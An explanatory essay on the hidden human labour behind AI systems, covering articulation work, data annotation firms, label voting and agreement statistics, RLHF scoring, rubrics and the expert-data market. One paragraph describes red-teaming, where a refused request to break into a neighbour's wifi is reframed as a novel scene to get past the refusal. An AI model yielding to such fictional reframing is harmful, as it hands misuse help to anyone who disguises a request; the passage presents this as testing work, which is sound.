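# The invisible human work behind AI systems, and what it means for their design

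## What invisible work is and where it enters an AI system

Invisible work is work that an organisation or a technical system needs but that its accounts, performance figures or job descriptions leave out. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a good deal of it. People label the examples an AI system learns from, grade its answers, step in when it fails, explain its decisions to the people affected, and keep correcting it for as long as it is in use. Companies that sell such systems as automatic seldom mention these people, and neither do many researchers who report the systems' accuracy.

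Sociologists developed the concept of invisible work in the 1980s while writing about housework, volunteering and the running of projects. Designers of workplace software adopted it in the 1990s because the official description of a job had proved a poor guide to building software for it.

### Unpaid work and the work of fitting things together

In everyday speech, work means what a person has to do to get paid. In *Invisible Work*, the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels (1987) argued that this definition leaves out a great deal, including the effort of keeping daily social life going and of building and maintaining institutions. Women did much of this work unpaid. People also see contributing to society through work as a moral expectation, so those whose work isn't counted lose credit as well as money. Daniels wanted a wider concept of work, partly so that these people would get more respect.

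Scholars have since applied her term to many types of labour with little agreement on what "invisibility" means, as Hatton (2017) notes in *Mechanisms of invisibility*. That is a fair complaint, and a reason to ask in each case who exactly fails to see what.

Anselm Strauss, also a sociologist, approached the subject through organisations. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) asked how the people on a project fit their separate tasks together. Limiting accidents on a mountain expedition, for example, takes a survey of the terrain and climate, the right gloves (perhaps made to order), someone who is good on ice, and a readiness to reassign everyone's duties when conditions change. Strauss called the work of arranging these things and keeping them coordinated articulation work, using "articulation" in the sense of joining parts. Some people do it explicitly, because coordinating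 is their job. Others do it implicitly, such as the secretaries on research projects, whom he called "unsung" coordinators.

One of his examples came from an early AI laboratory, where Susan Leigh Star had studied a large research programme whose leader gave the researchers great freedom. A researcher would separate out a problem, work on it alone for a while and then try to "restore" it to the main project. This could be difficult, because nobody had said who should do it or how.

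Geoffrey Bowker and Star, in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a passage of their book *Sorting Things Out* (1999), define articulation work as work done in real time to get things back on track when something unexpected happens. In their example, the host of a talk forgets to order a projector, and someone has to put together a printed handout in a hurry. Head nurses, parents and air traffic controllers do this kind of work all day. Software based on a flow chart of the talk would include the speaker, the audience and the projector, but would have no place for the handout. Coordination tools don't necessarily solve the problem. Bowker and Star, citing Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone, note that managing articulation work can itself become articulation work. A shared calendar, for example, saves phone calls, but someone has to keep it accurate.

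### Visible to whom

These ideas converged in computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how groups work together through computers. In 1999 the field's main journal published a special issue on invisible work, guest-edited by Bonnie Nardi and Yrjö Engeström. The issue opened with a paper by Star and Strauss. Strauss had died while they were writing it.

Star and Strauss (1999) wrote in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." Observers infer that work is going on from indicators such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. The same activity may not count as work in a setting where people look for other indicators. Their example comes from Mary Kathleen Driscoll's study of a convent, where outsiders ask the nuns to say particular prayers for the sick and the troubled, and there is always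 a waiting list. An old nun who can no longer leave her bed cannot scrub floors, but she can shorten the list by praying. The convent values her as a worker, though people elsewhere might think she had nothing to do.

Argument can also change what counts as work. Before the women's movement of the 1970s, most people saw cleaning and child-rearing as acts of love or a natural role. Campaigners such as the British group Wages for Housework insisted that this was work with economic value, and in May 1996 Canada's census included questions about unpaid work for the first time.

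Star and Strauss describe three ways work becomes invisible. In one, the employer sees the work but treats the worker as absent. Judith Rollins, an African American sociologist who took jobs as a maid for her research, recorded employers who supervised the cleaning closely but talked about intimate matters in front of the maid as if the room were empty. One employer turned the heating down whenever she went out, even though the maid was still in the house.

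Everyone on a ward sees the nurse, but much of her work goes unnoticed because people simply expect it as part of "care". Hospitals routinely threw nursing records away once the patient had gone home. To make nurses' work more visible, a group at the University of Iowa developed a classification of everything nurses do, with help from more than 300 nurses and nursing researchers. But greater visibility can also bring more surveillance and paperwork, as Star and Strauss note, citing Ina Wagner's study of nursing. Lucy Suchman described a similar trade-off for work in general.

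In other cases, abstract indicators hide both the worker and the work. Managers who never visit a workplace divide up its budget by productivity figures, so anything the figures omit doesn't count toward funding. Yrjö and Ritva Engeström found a modest example among cleaners in Finnish companies. The standard for good cleaning was based on visible dirt and how often each surface was cleaned, which works poorly when the concern is bacteria or air quality. Star and Strauss also include goods that people buy far from where they are made, because the buyer sees only the product. Software delivered over the internet fits that description well.

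Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the special issue, sorts the material differently, into four kinds:

- work in places where nobody looks, such as the searching that reference librarians do behind the scenes;
- work that managers define as routine although it takes knowledge and problem-solving, such as that of telephone operators;
- work by people who go unnoticed themselves, such as domestic workers;
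- informal activity that appears in no job description, such as open-ended meetings, gossip and storytelling.

The two schemes overlap. Both include the maid, and the informal activity comes close to Strauss's articulation work. An investigator can use Nardi's list to decide where to look, but Star and Strauss better explain how somebody can look straight at work and miss it.

Nardi is concerned that when managers reorganise, they allot no time or staff to work they do not know about. Apple closed its well-regarded company library during a round of budget cuts, after an executive on a tour remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Nardi blames the closure only partly on the invisibility of the librarians' work, and Apple did need to save money.

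The telephone operators are a stronger example because someone tested a remedy. Michael Muller studied directory assistance at US West, a large American telephone company, and found that operators helped callers turn half-formed requests into answerable ones. Managers had missed this work, and so had researchers, whose methods broke the job into repetitive steps. Both had in mind a "canonical call", a standard conversation that real calls often didn't follow, and a partly automated system designed around it worked poorly. Muller and his colleagues changed which parts of the conversation the machine and the operator each handled, and how long each part took. Customers and operators accepted the new version more readily, and each enquiry took less working time. Nardi reports these gains but not their size. The system was a close precursor of today's customer-service chatbots, and knowledge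 of the hidden work improved it by the company's own measure.

### Work and labour

In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) want to separate "work" from "labour", which everyday English and much computing research treat as near-synonyms. They reviewed 313 papers on labour and workplaces from human–computer interaction, the study of how people use and design computing systems. They use "work" to mean the concrete activity that produces something useful, such as a clean office or a labelled photograph. "Labour" is human effort considered as a source of economic value that someone else appropriates. This idea comes from Marx, who argued that an employer buys a person's capacity to work for a certain period and profits by getting more value out of that period than the wages cost.

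Keeping one's temper with a difficult relative, for example, is emotion work, but a flight attendant's smile is emotional labour because the airline sells it as part of the ticket.

Whether researchers speak of "work" or "labour" affects the questions they ask. Those who study work ask how people do a task and which tools would help, while those who study labour ask who sets the pace and who keeps the proceeds. Qin and Cheon imagine a tool that selects and manages crowd workers, people who take small paid tasks online. The tool might succeed in terms of workflow, with every task assigned and no time lost, but the workers could still be easy to replace and stuck making interchangeable fragments of a product they never see.

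Invisible work and invisible labour are not quite the same. A daughter who helps her father fill in an online form does invisible work, but she isn't necessarily producing value for a company.

Some readers will not accept the theory behind the distinction. Qin and Cheon point out that neoclassical economists see labour simply as work done for a fair wage, and hold that value arises in market exchange. Even with that disagreement, we can still ask who gains from an activity and on what terms. Qin and Cheon also claim that the profit motive is what makes work invisible, which is harder to accept as a general rule. Star and Strauss trace the neglect of background work to the low status of the people who do it and to the way it blurs into everything around it, and both causes would also operate in a charity, which doesn't seek profit.

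### Where people enter a bank's chatbot

A hypothetical bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about cards, payments and loans. The bank licenses a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce new text, and hires a contractor to adapt the model.

Human work enters the system long before the first customer uses it. The contractor's workers read thousands of old customer messages and tag each one "lost card", "disputed payment" and so on, following written instructions. This tagging is called annotation. Other workers mark the better of two possible answers or write a model answer themselves, and the developer trains the system further on this human feedback. Both are forms of data work, which means producing, labelling, checking and grading the data used to train and test AI systems. The bank's own call-centre staff also contribute, because their past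 replies to customers now serve as training material. Qin and Cheon call this transfer of workers' skill into machinery "absorption".

The annotators see the messages but perhaps not the name of the bank. Their supervisor sees how many items each annotator finishes in an hour. The bank's project manager receives a dataset and an accuracy figure, and the customer sees none of this.

After the launch, there are some messages the software can't handle. It passes them to an employee in a contact centre, who types a reply that appears in the same window under the chatbot's name. Stand-in work is when a person does, live or shortly afterwards, what the product supposedly does by itself. When firms buy this work on demand, it is part of what Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call ghost work. The employee and the shift supervisor know who wrote the reply, but the customer doesn't. The bank's directors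 probably don't either, because they read a monthly figure for the share of conversations that ended without a visible transfer to a person.

In an invented example, 700 out of 1,000 conversations end without a transfer, and the directors read "70 per cent automated". In 150 of those 700, an employee writes at least one of the replies, and in another 60 the customer gives up and goes to a branch. The software handles the remaining 490 on its own, or 49 per cent of the total. The reported figure is too high without anyone lying, because the indicator counts abandoned questions as answered and employees' replies as the software's.

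A clerk at the branch counter meets one of those 60 customers, whose card the system has blocked. She works out what happened, calms him down, explains a decision she had no part in and rings a colleague who can reverse it. This is mediation, the work people do between a system and those its decisions affect. Like the nurse, she is plainly visible to the customer and the branch manager, but the manager's records show a twenty-minute visit and the chatbot team's records show a closed conversation. The customer has worked too, by rephrasing his question four times and then travelling into town. If the developer uses his rephrasings to improve its product, his effort has also produced value for a company and begins to look like labour under Qin and Cheon's definition.

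Invisible work also includes repair. When the bank raises its overdraft fee, the chatbot keeps quoting the old one until an employee who reads complaints notices the pattern, rewrites the document the chatbot takes its answers from, and tests the result. Someone else reads the conversations that a filter has flagged as abusive. Sarah Fox and colleagues use the term "patchwork" for the human effort that fills the gap between what an AI system is said to do and what it actually does. Colleagues can see this work, and a fault log may record it, but customers mostly cannot see it. According to Star and Karen Ruhleder, one characteristic of infrastructure is that people notice it when it breaks down. A quick repair therefore leaves most users with no sign that anyone made one.

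When the fee changed, somebody also had to warn the contact centre, send the branches a note and tell the contractor that its labelling instructions were out of date. If these tasks fall to whoever notices they need doing, they are the implicit articulation work that Strauss saw secretaries doing, and they may not be in either the bank's or the contractor's budget.

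## How labelled data is made

In supervised learning, a developer gives a program thousands of examples with the right answer for each, such as photographs tagged "dog" or "other". The program adjusts itself until it can tag new photographs. Somebody has to decide which tags, or labels, to use, and then somebody has to attach them to the examples.

Generative AI still relies on people to label data. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes Kenyan workers who zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Others rank language models' answers. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), still describes the workforce as hidden and undervalued.

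### Kinds of data work

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, sorted data work by what it does for the AI system. They studied online platforms that hand out small paid tasks in France, using 908 questionnaires from workers on one platform and interviews with workers, clients and platform owners. They arrived at three functions:

- Preparation comes before training. Workers generate data, for instance by reading sentences aloud for a voice assistant, or they annotate data that already exists.
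- Verification comes after the system is running. One woman spent six months listening to recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant and correcting its transcriptions.
- Impersonation is their name for stand-in work.

The categories overlap, since the woman's corrections also became new training data. Tubaro and colleagues expected the demand to last because, by the time computers could tell dogs from other animals, clients were asking for outlines exact to the pixel.

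*A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) classifies data work by the kind of organisation it takes place in. It draws on a decade of research on outsourcing and on 46 interviews with workers and managers at Sama, a data-work company, in Kenya and Uganda. Its six types are defined by who provides the service and whether the workers are self-employed or staff.

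| Provider | Self-employed workers online | Employees on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Company offering many services | Generalist platform (Amazon Mechanical Turk) | Generalist outsourcing firm |
| Company specialising in AI data | AI data platform (Appen) | AI data outsourcing firm (Sama, CloudFactory) |
| The AI developer itself | Internal platform (Microsoft's UHRS) | In-house data team |

Muldoon and colleagues also set out the stages that data passes through: collection, curation (choosing which items are worth labelling), annotation, quality assurance, model training, and model evaluation. Annotation takes the most time. Their definition is narrower than that of Tubaro and colleagues and excludes some impersonation, such as answering customers' chat messages.

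The type of organisation affects what happens when a label is wrong. On a generalist platform, where strangers answer the tasks a client posts, the client can refuse to pay for a poor answer but usually can't send it back. An outsourcing firm will redo a batch, and it has managers the client can call.

### The client's brief

In the summer of 2019, a small annotation firm in Sofia was labelling photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang followed this project for their paper *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They spent several weeks at this firm and at a larger one in Buenos Aires, and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and staff of a company that uses labelled images. Both firms recruit from poor or vulnerable groups, and nearly all the annotators in Sofia were refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

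Before anyone in Sofia opened a picture, the client had drawn up the list of car parts, devised a scheme for classifying the type and severity of damage, written step-by-step instructions with sample pictures, and built the annotators' software. The founder of the Sofia firm, whom the researchers call Eva, believed the pictures would be used to train an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali, who briefed and supervised the annotators, didn't know what the pictures were for and hadn't asked.

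Workers on platforms often know little about what their labels are for. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed some who had circled tomatoes in pictures of salads. One guessed that the task was for a nutrition app. Another couldn't make sense of it, thinking that everyone knows what a tomato is. A labeller who doesn't know the purpose of the task can't tell whether to circle a half-hidden slice.

The client's choice of label also largely determines the price. Tubaro and colleagues report that clients pay one or two US cents for putting an image into a category, less than ten cents for drawing a box around an object, and a few dollars for marking out every pixel of a scene. Having several people label the same image costs more. These prices don't show how much the workers receive.

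### Hiring and training

Eva explained the client's instructions in English and Ali translated them into Arabic. Five annotators then tried the task in the office while he walked around answering questions. Afterwards they worked from home and sent him questions by chat. When their labels differed, he called them back to the office. Eva thought most errors came from people reading the instructions differently, and she wanted to fix this through "the standardization of everyone's understanding." At this stage the firm needs annotators to use their judgement, but to do so consistently with one another.

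Larger firms have a more formal routine. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for the car industry. They also interviewed ten people who run or manage annotation and twelve practitioners who use the results. All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, which the firms required. Applicants commonly also had to pass a programming test, though none of the 25 had ever needed to program on the job.

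New recruits usually got about two weeks of general training, then a few days on the rules of each project. The manuals and introductory course didn't cover everything they needed to know. One annotator had learned to look through a whole folder of images before labelling any of them, and to work across each picture in one direction to miss less. Another took two weeks to discover the software's keyboard shortcuts, which made him much faster. Team leaders could pass on these techniques in the project briefing, but firms sometimes skipped the briefing when a client was in a hurry.

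The degree requirement and the coding test made the job look like a way into AI engineering, and more than half the annotators had taken it as one. Only one of the 25 had moved into data science, through online courses he took on his own. Most had moved up from labelling to checking, often within six months, but only two had risen above senior checker. According to the managers, annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months, so a firm regularly loses people who have learned to do the job well.

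Most of the workers were nevertheless proud of their contribution. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, published a small set of interviews from China and Australia in which one data worker was more bitter: "We do the manual work so that they get the credit for the intelligence."

### Labelling to a target

For each photograph in the Sofia job, the annotator picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and chose its type and severity. The client had set the options, but the annotator still had to decide where a scratch ended and how bad a dent was. Software increasingly does part of this work. It may draw a rough outline for a person to correct, or label the items for which its confidence score is high and leave people with a higher share of doubtful ones.

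*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotation teams and their clients negotiate the time allowed for each judgement. One of the researchers spent 160 hours in two Indian annotation centres in 2022, talking with 30 annotators and 15 team leaders and managers. For a new type of task, the team labels a sample for about an hour and proposes its average speed to the client as the target. The client can refuse. On one mapping project, the team found 50 tasks an hour realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Managers who might have resisted were also hoping to sell the client a larger contract.

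A senior manager objected that an hour's sample is a poor guide to the tenth hour of the same task, or the third week. Targets may also rise. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that her target had risen from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. Annotators had no say in their targets, and some firms set the same target for slow techniques, such as marking every pixel, as for quick ones.

The Indian centres quantified nearly everything. Annotators entered their output in a spreadsheet every hour. Managers rated them from 1 to 4 based on speed, error counts and a "goodwill" score, which covered things like compliance, flexibility and helping teammates.

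Much of the annotators' judgement went unrecorded in the spreadsheet. They tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask whether a shopper in a blurred video was taking an apple or putting it back. Once, an automatic checkout had drawn up a bill for an adult with three children who kept dropping things into the basket, some of which the adult put back. Several annotators each followed one child through the footage, then worked out together what the family had taken. The system that tracked their tasks credited each one to a single person, so it couldn't record the help. The accuracy of the labels depended on this kind of coordination, which Strauss called articulation work.

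The targets also affected what ended up in the data. An annotator called Teju couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could the colleagues she asked. One of them advised her to press "Skip Task", because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. Skipping made sense for Teju, but if annotators skip ambiguous items, the developer may get a dataset with fewer ambiguous cases than the finished system will have to handle.

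### Checking, returning and redoing

In Sofia, Ali reviewed the pictures every day and Eva made the final check. The Indian firms that Wang and colleagues describe had three levels of review. One checker for every four or five annotators went through each label, a senior checker looked at a random sample, and a project manager inspected the batch before delivery. Scripts caught missing boxes and wrong attributes, while people caught other problems, such as a program that tended to shift all the boxes slightly before it crashed.

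The client sets the accuracy that the labels must reach. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama required at least 95 per cent on every project, and that some clients building self-driving vehicles wanted 98 or 99. At one of the Indian centres, the client's contract included no checkers. The centre checked every task anyway, at its own expense, hoping the client would later pay for a checking team. These checks were part of the reason the client got good data.

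Managers and annotators in Sofia and Buenos Aires told Miceli and colleagues, in various ways, that "accuracy" means agreement with what the client wants. An annotator takes a doubt to the reviewer, who takes it to a team leader, and from there it goes to the quality department and then the client. One reviewer in Buenos Aires had been sure of her reading of some instructions until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along, apparently without considering that the instructions might have been unclear.

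One annotator interviewed by Wang and colleagues objected when a client rejected his team's batch of roadside grass labels. The client complained that the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, but the guideline had never mentioned this distinction, and in some images it was barely visible. The annotator pointed out that where a fence stood between the road and the verge, the distinction could make no difference to a car that kept its distance from obstacles. He had been hired partly for his technical knowledge, and this was a reasonable engineering argument, but it came across as laziness and the batch stayed rejected. The annotators had to redo the images, and at these firms redone work did not count towards the day's target.

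### What a majority vote keeps and loses

Another way to check labels is to give the same item to several people and keep the majority answer. This suits platforms, where no supervisor oversees the workers.

Suppose three people independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five people, it is right 94.2 per cent of the time.

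The gain depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose that in one photograph out of ten, a reflection looks so much like a scratch that everybody labels it as one. If each person is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, they are right 88.9 per cent of the time on the other photographs. The majority of three is right on 96.6 per cent of those but on none of the reflections, so its overall accuracy is 86.9 per cent. Adding more labellers can never raise it above 90 per cent. If all the mistakes are shared, three people do no better than one and cost three times as much. A gap in the instructions, like the missing line about dry grass, can easily cause shared mistakes.

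Clients often have no answer key, since they are paying for the labels in order to get one. They can still measure how far labellers agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two annotators each call half the pictures "damaged", and they agree on 85 per cent of all the pictures. By chance, both would say "damaged" a quarter of the time and "undamaged" another quarter, so the expected agreement is 50 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7.

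If both annotators call 90 per cent of the pictures "damaged", however, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. The same 85 per cent agreement then gives a kappa of only about 0.17, so a client learns little from a firm that reports only "85 per cent agreement".

Kappa measures how consistently annotators label the data, not whether their labels are correct. If two annotators both mistake a reflection for a scratch, their kappa goes up. Training annotators to interpret the instructions the same way also raises it, even if the instructions are poor.

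Voting also discards information. If five people judge whether a dent is "moderate" or "severe", they might all choose "severe" for one car but split three to two in favour of "severe" for another. If the dataset keeps only the winning label, nobody who uses it later can tell the clear case from the doubtful one. An engineer testing a model will count "moderate" as an error for either car. The two dissenters may have been careless or may have known more about cars than the other three. The client had already paid for all five votes and could have kept them at little extra cost.

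Developers call the stored answers "ground truth". *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper, argues that this "truth" is a consensus that people have constructed, usually based on definitions that experts and developers gave the annotators. It adds that disagreement between annotators can reflect social and cultural differences. This applies more to labels that may depend on the reader, such as whether a comment is insulting, than to labels such as whether a car has four doors.

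The firms in Sofia and Buenos Aires kept even less record of disagreement. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators there mostly settled doubts by asking a superior, and seldom by discussing them as equals or measuring agreement. They also found that the firms documented little about who had decided what.

### Whether the bias comes from the labeller

A client's instructions can skew labels, whatever the annotators' own preconceptions. Earlier research, Miceli and colleagues write, had mostly blamed those preconceptions. In another job in Sofia, a client wanted faces labelled in photographs like those on a mobile phone, to train a face-recognition model. The instructions listed two sexes, a few age bands and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no entry for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came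 from, or for Africans who aren't American. Even an unprejudiced annotator would have had to put such faces under one of the seven headings.

None of the annotators objected. Ali thought the job was easy and said nobody had asked him any questions about it. The researchers take this as a sign of how natural the categories had come to seem. Short deadlines, limited English and the need for the next job also discourage questions, and could also explain the silence. An intern at the firm thought clients might prefer a contractor who "doesn't ask too many questions."

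For a test project in Buenos Aires, a prospective client let the annotators make up their own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. They began with five and soon wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Even then, they tried to guess what the client would value most, according to the quality analyst, so the client influenced the labels without giving any instructions.

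In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) found much the same pattern in a larger body of material. They analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. Clients used the instructions to impose their own ways of classifying things, and workers who depended on the income avoided questioning them.

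All this evidence comes from interviews, documents and observation, which can show how a client's view reaches the labels but not how much of the error that view accounts for. Miceli and colleagues also chose firms with clear hierarchies because they expected labelling decisions to be easier to trace there. Their findings may not apply to a platform where thousands of strangers work alone.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a different task, writing test questions. It covers 14 benchmarks, sets of test questions for language models, for which online workers wrote the questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73 per cent of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern of wording, as did about 61 per cent of the questions the workers then wrote. For two of the benchmarks, the pattern was much rarer in questions written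 by workers who saw no examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

The pattern also inflated the models' scores. When trained on the full data, the smaller models scored about 7 per cent lower on questions that lacked it, and the larger ones about 3 per cent lower. In one benchmark the workers amplified the pattern, asking for the name of a person or thing in about 59 per cent of their questions, although only about 36 per cent of the examples did so. Writing a question leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label from a list, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to the car photographs.

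Another reason to look beyond individual annotators is that other people's votes can cancel out one person's odd habits, which affect only the items that person labels. A fault in the instructions affects everyone, so voting can't remove it. Nor can voting remove an assumption that most of the annotators share because they come from the same place or have the same schooling. That bias comes from the labellers, but no single one of them is responsible for it.

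The claim that bias comes from individual labellers is therefore too narrow, but they may still contribute to it. They have to decide whether a face looks over 65, for example, and may differ on that in systematic ways. None of these studies gave the same pictures to labellers from several backgrounds under two versions of the instructions, which would help show how much the labels depend on the person and how much on the wording.

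## Human feedback and expert work for language models

The kind of label that teaches a program to recognize a dented car door can't teach a language model to write, because one question may have many good answers and far more bad ones. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, very little of which people label. The resulting model is fluent but awkward to use, and may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. People do most of their work in the later stages, which developers call post-training.

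### What people do after the first stage

In the most direct method, a worker makes up a prompt, meaning a request a user might type, and writes the reply the chatbot should give. The developer then trains the model to imitate these replies. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces a recruiting email for this kind of job from Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with experts. According to the email, Mercor's "generalists" write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output.

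Ranking is quicker. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a worker marks the best one. Workers also grade real users' conversations with the model. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information.

Other workers write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading the answers to a prompt. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. Some wrote rubrics, and some graded other people's rubrics. Others wrote ideal answers, or explained every step towards an answer in the voice of a chatbot reasoning to itself.

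Models that carry out tasks with office software, known as agents, also need simulated workplaces to train in. Dzieza describes projects that Mercor calls world-building, in which lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a team from their own profession. They get email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and produce a hundred or more documents for an imaginary project, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. A second team uses the documents to set tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics for grading later attempts. For a programming task, the check may just be software that tests whether the model's code works.

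In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. A worker might ask how to break into a neighbour's wifi, get a refusal, and then present the same request as a scene in a novel. If the trick works, the developer can use the conversation both to train the model to refuse and to test the next version.

### How a ranking becomes a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers commonly turn rankings into numbers. They train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r, that fits the choices people made. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which researchers still cite in work such as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026):

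P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In this model, each answer has a strength, exp(r), and A's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the formula.

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. When A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, so the probability that A is preferred is 1 / 1.368, or about 73 per cent. A lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

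The reward model begins with more or less arbitrary scores. For each human choice, training nudges the scores to make that choice more probable, in proportion to how unlikely the model had rated it. Suppose response A already scores 1 point higher than response B. A worker who picks A widens the gap with a nudge of 0.27, while one who picks B narrows it with a nudge of 0.73. If 73 workers out of 100 pick A, the nudges cancel out, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, and the gap stays at about 1.

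The scores can therefore reflect disagreement that a majority vote discards, if the developer keeps all 100 choices. If the developer keeps only the majority choice, every recorded choice favours A, and training keeps widening the gap between the scores.

The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads most of these answers. The workers' choices affect the scores only through the reward model, so any mistakes it made in generalising from those choices affect the scores too.

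A single scale also hides some disagreements. Suppose half the workers choose a blunt answer over a gentle one 90 per cent of the time, and the other half choose the gentle one just as often. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so the two get equal scores, just as they would if none of the workers had a preference.

It matters, then, whose choices a developer collects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, screened workers for agreement, which makes sense if workers are meant to apply the developer's standard. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, mostly let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few for very poor work. They treated workers' choices as evidence of what helpful and harmless answers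 look like, and hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller one with more checking.

### Why rubrics spread

A ranking shows which answer somebody preferred, but not why. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. These models also need a large number of comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data.

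Developers had already found a way round the problem in mathematics and programming. Software can compare an answer with the known result, or run the code, so a model can improve by trial and error with nobody grading it. Dzieza reports that the industry was increasingly worried about a plateau at the time, because models trained on people's grades sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful, with programming the exception. Software can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so AI companies began paying professionals, billions of dollars in total, to write criteria precise enough to serve as a test.

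Gunjal and colleagues calculate the score as a weighted share:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion yes or no. In the experiments, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a "pitfall", a common or dangerous error, has a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back. A hypothetical rubric might have an essential criterion for stating the legal deadline, an important one for advising a written request first, an optional one for offering a template letter, and a pitfall for making up a law. An answer that meets the first three criteria but cites a nonexistent law scores 2.0 out of a possible 2.9, or 0.69. An answer that gives only the deadline and invents nothing scores 1.9, or 0.66. Training would push the model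 towards the first answer, which a lawyer would probably reject. So the expert has to judge how much each criterion matters as well as what to include. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and got their best results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark.

Rubrics are useful even where automatic tests exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that mark down faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right. It also describes a project in which rubrics and automatic tests together worked better than either alone.

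A developer can also reuse a rubric. Once a person has written it, a machine can use it to grade any number of answers. In the experiments at Scale AI, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so a single pass through the 20,000 medical prompts would produce 320,000 answers. A person who spent two minutes grading each would need more than 10,000 hours.

### The market in late 2026

Mercor has grown quickly on this demand. It raised $350 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion (Mercor, 2025). In November 2026, its co-founder and chief executive announced another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Some of that money bought shares from employees, but the company hasn't disclosed how much, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Riley also reports that, according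 to Foody, annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a year) passed $2 billion in June.

Foody describes "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. They can't all have steady work. Mercor's website lists total payments of $4 million a day and average pay of more than $95 an hour, which comes to at most about 42,000 hours of work a day, or about 30 seconds for each of five million people. Dzieza earlier reported a company figure of around 30,000 people working each week, which is a better guide to the size of the active workforce.

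Mercor's main rivals include Surge AI and Scale AI, whose platform Outlier also recruits freelancers. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) likened such firms' pitch to an Uber for people who train AI. Dzieza reports that Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates and that Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and recording artists with platinum albums. The firms recruit where graduates look for jobs. Nieman Lab interviewed Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate whom an Outlier recruiter had contacted through her university's careers portal.

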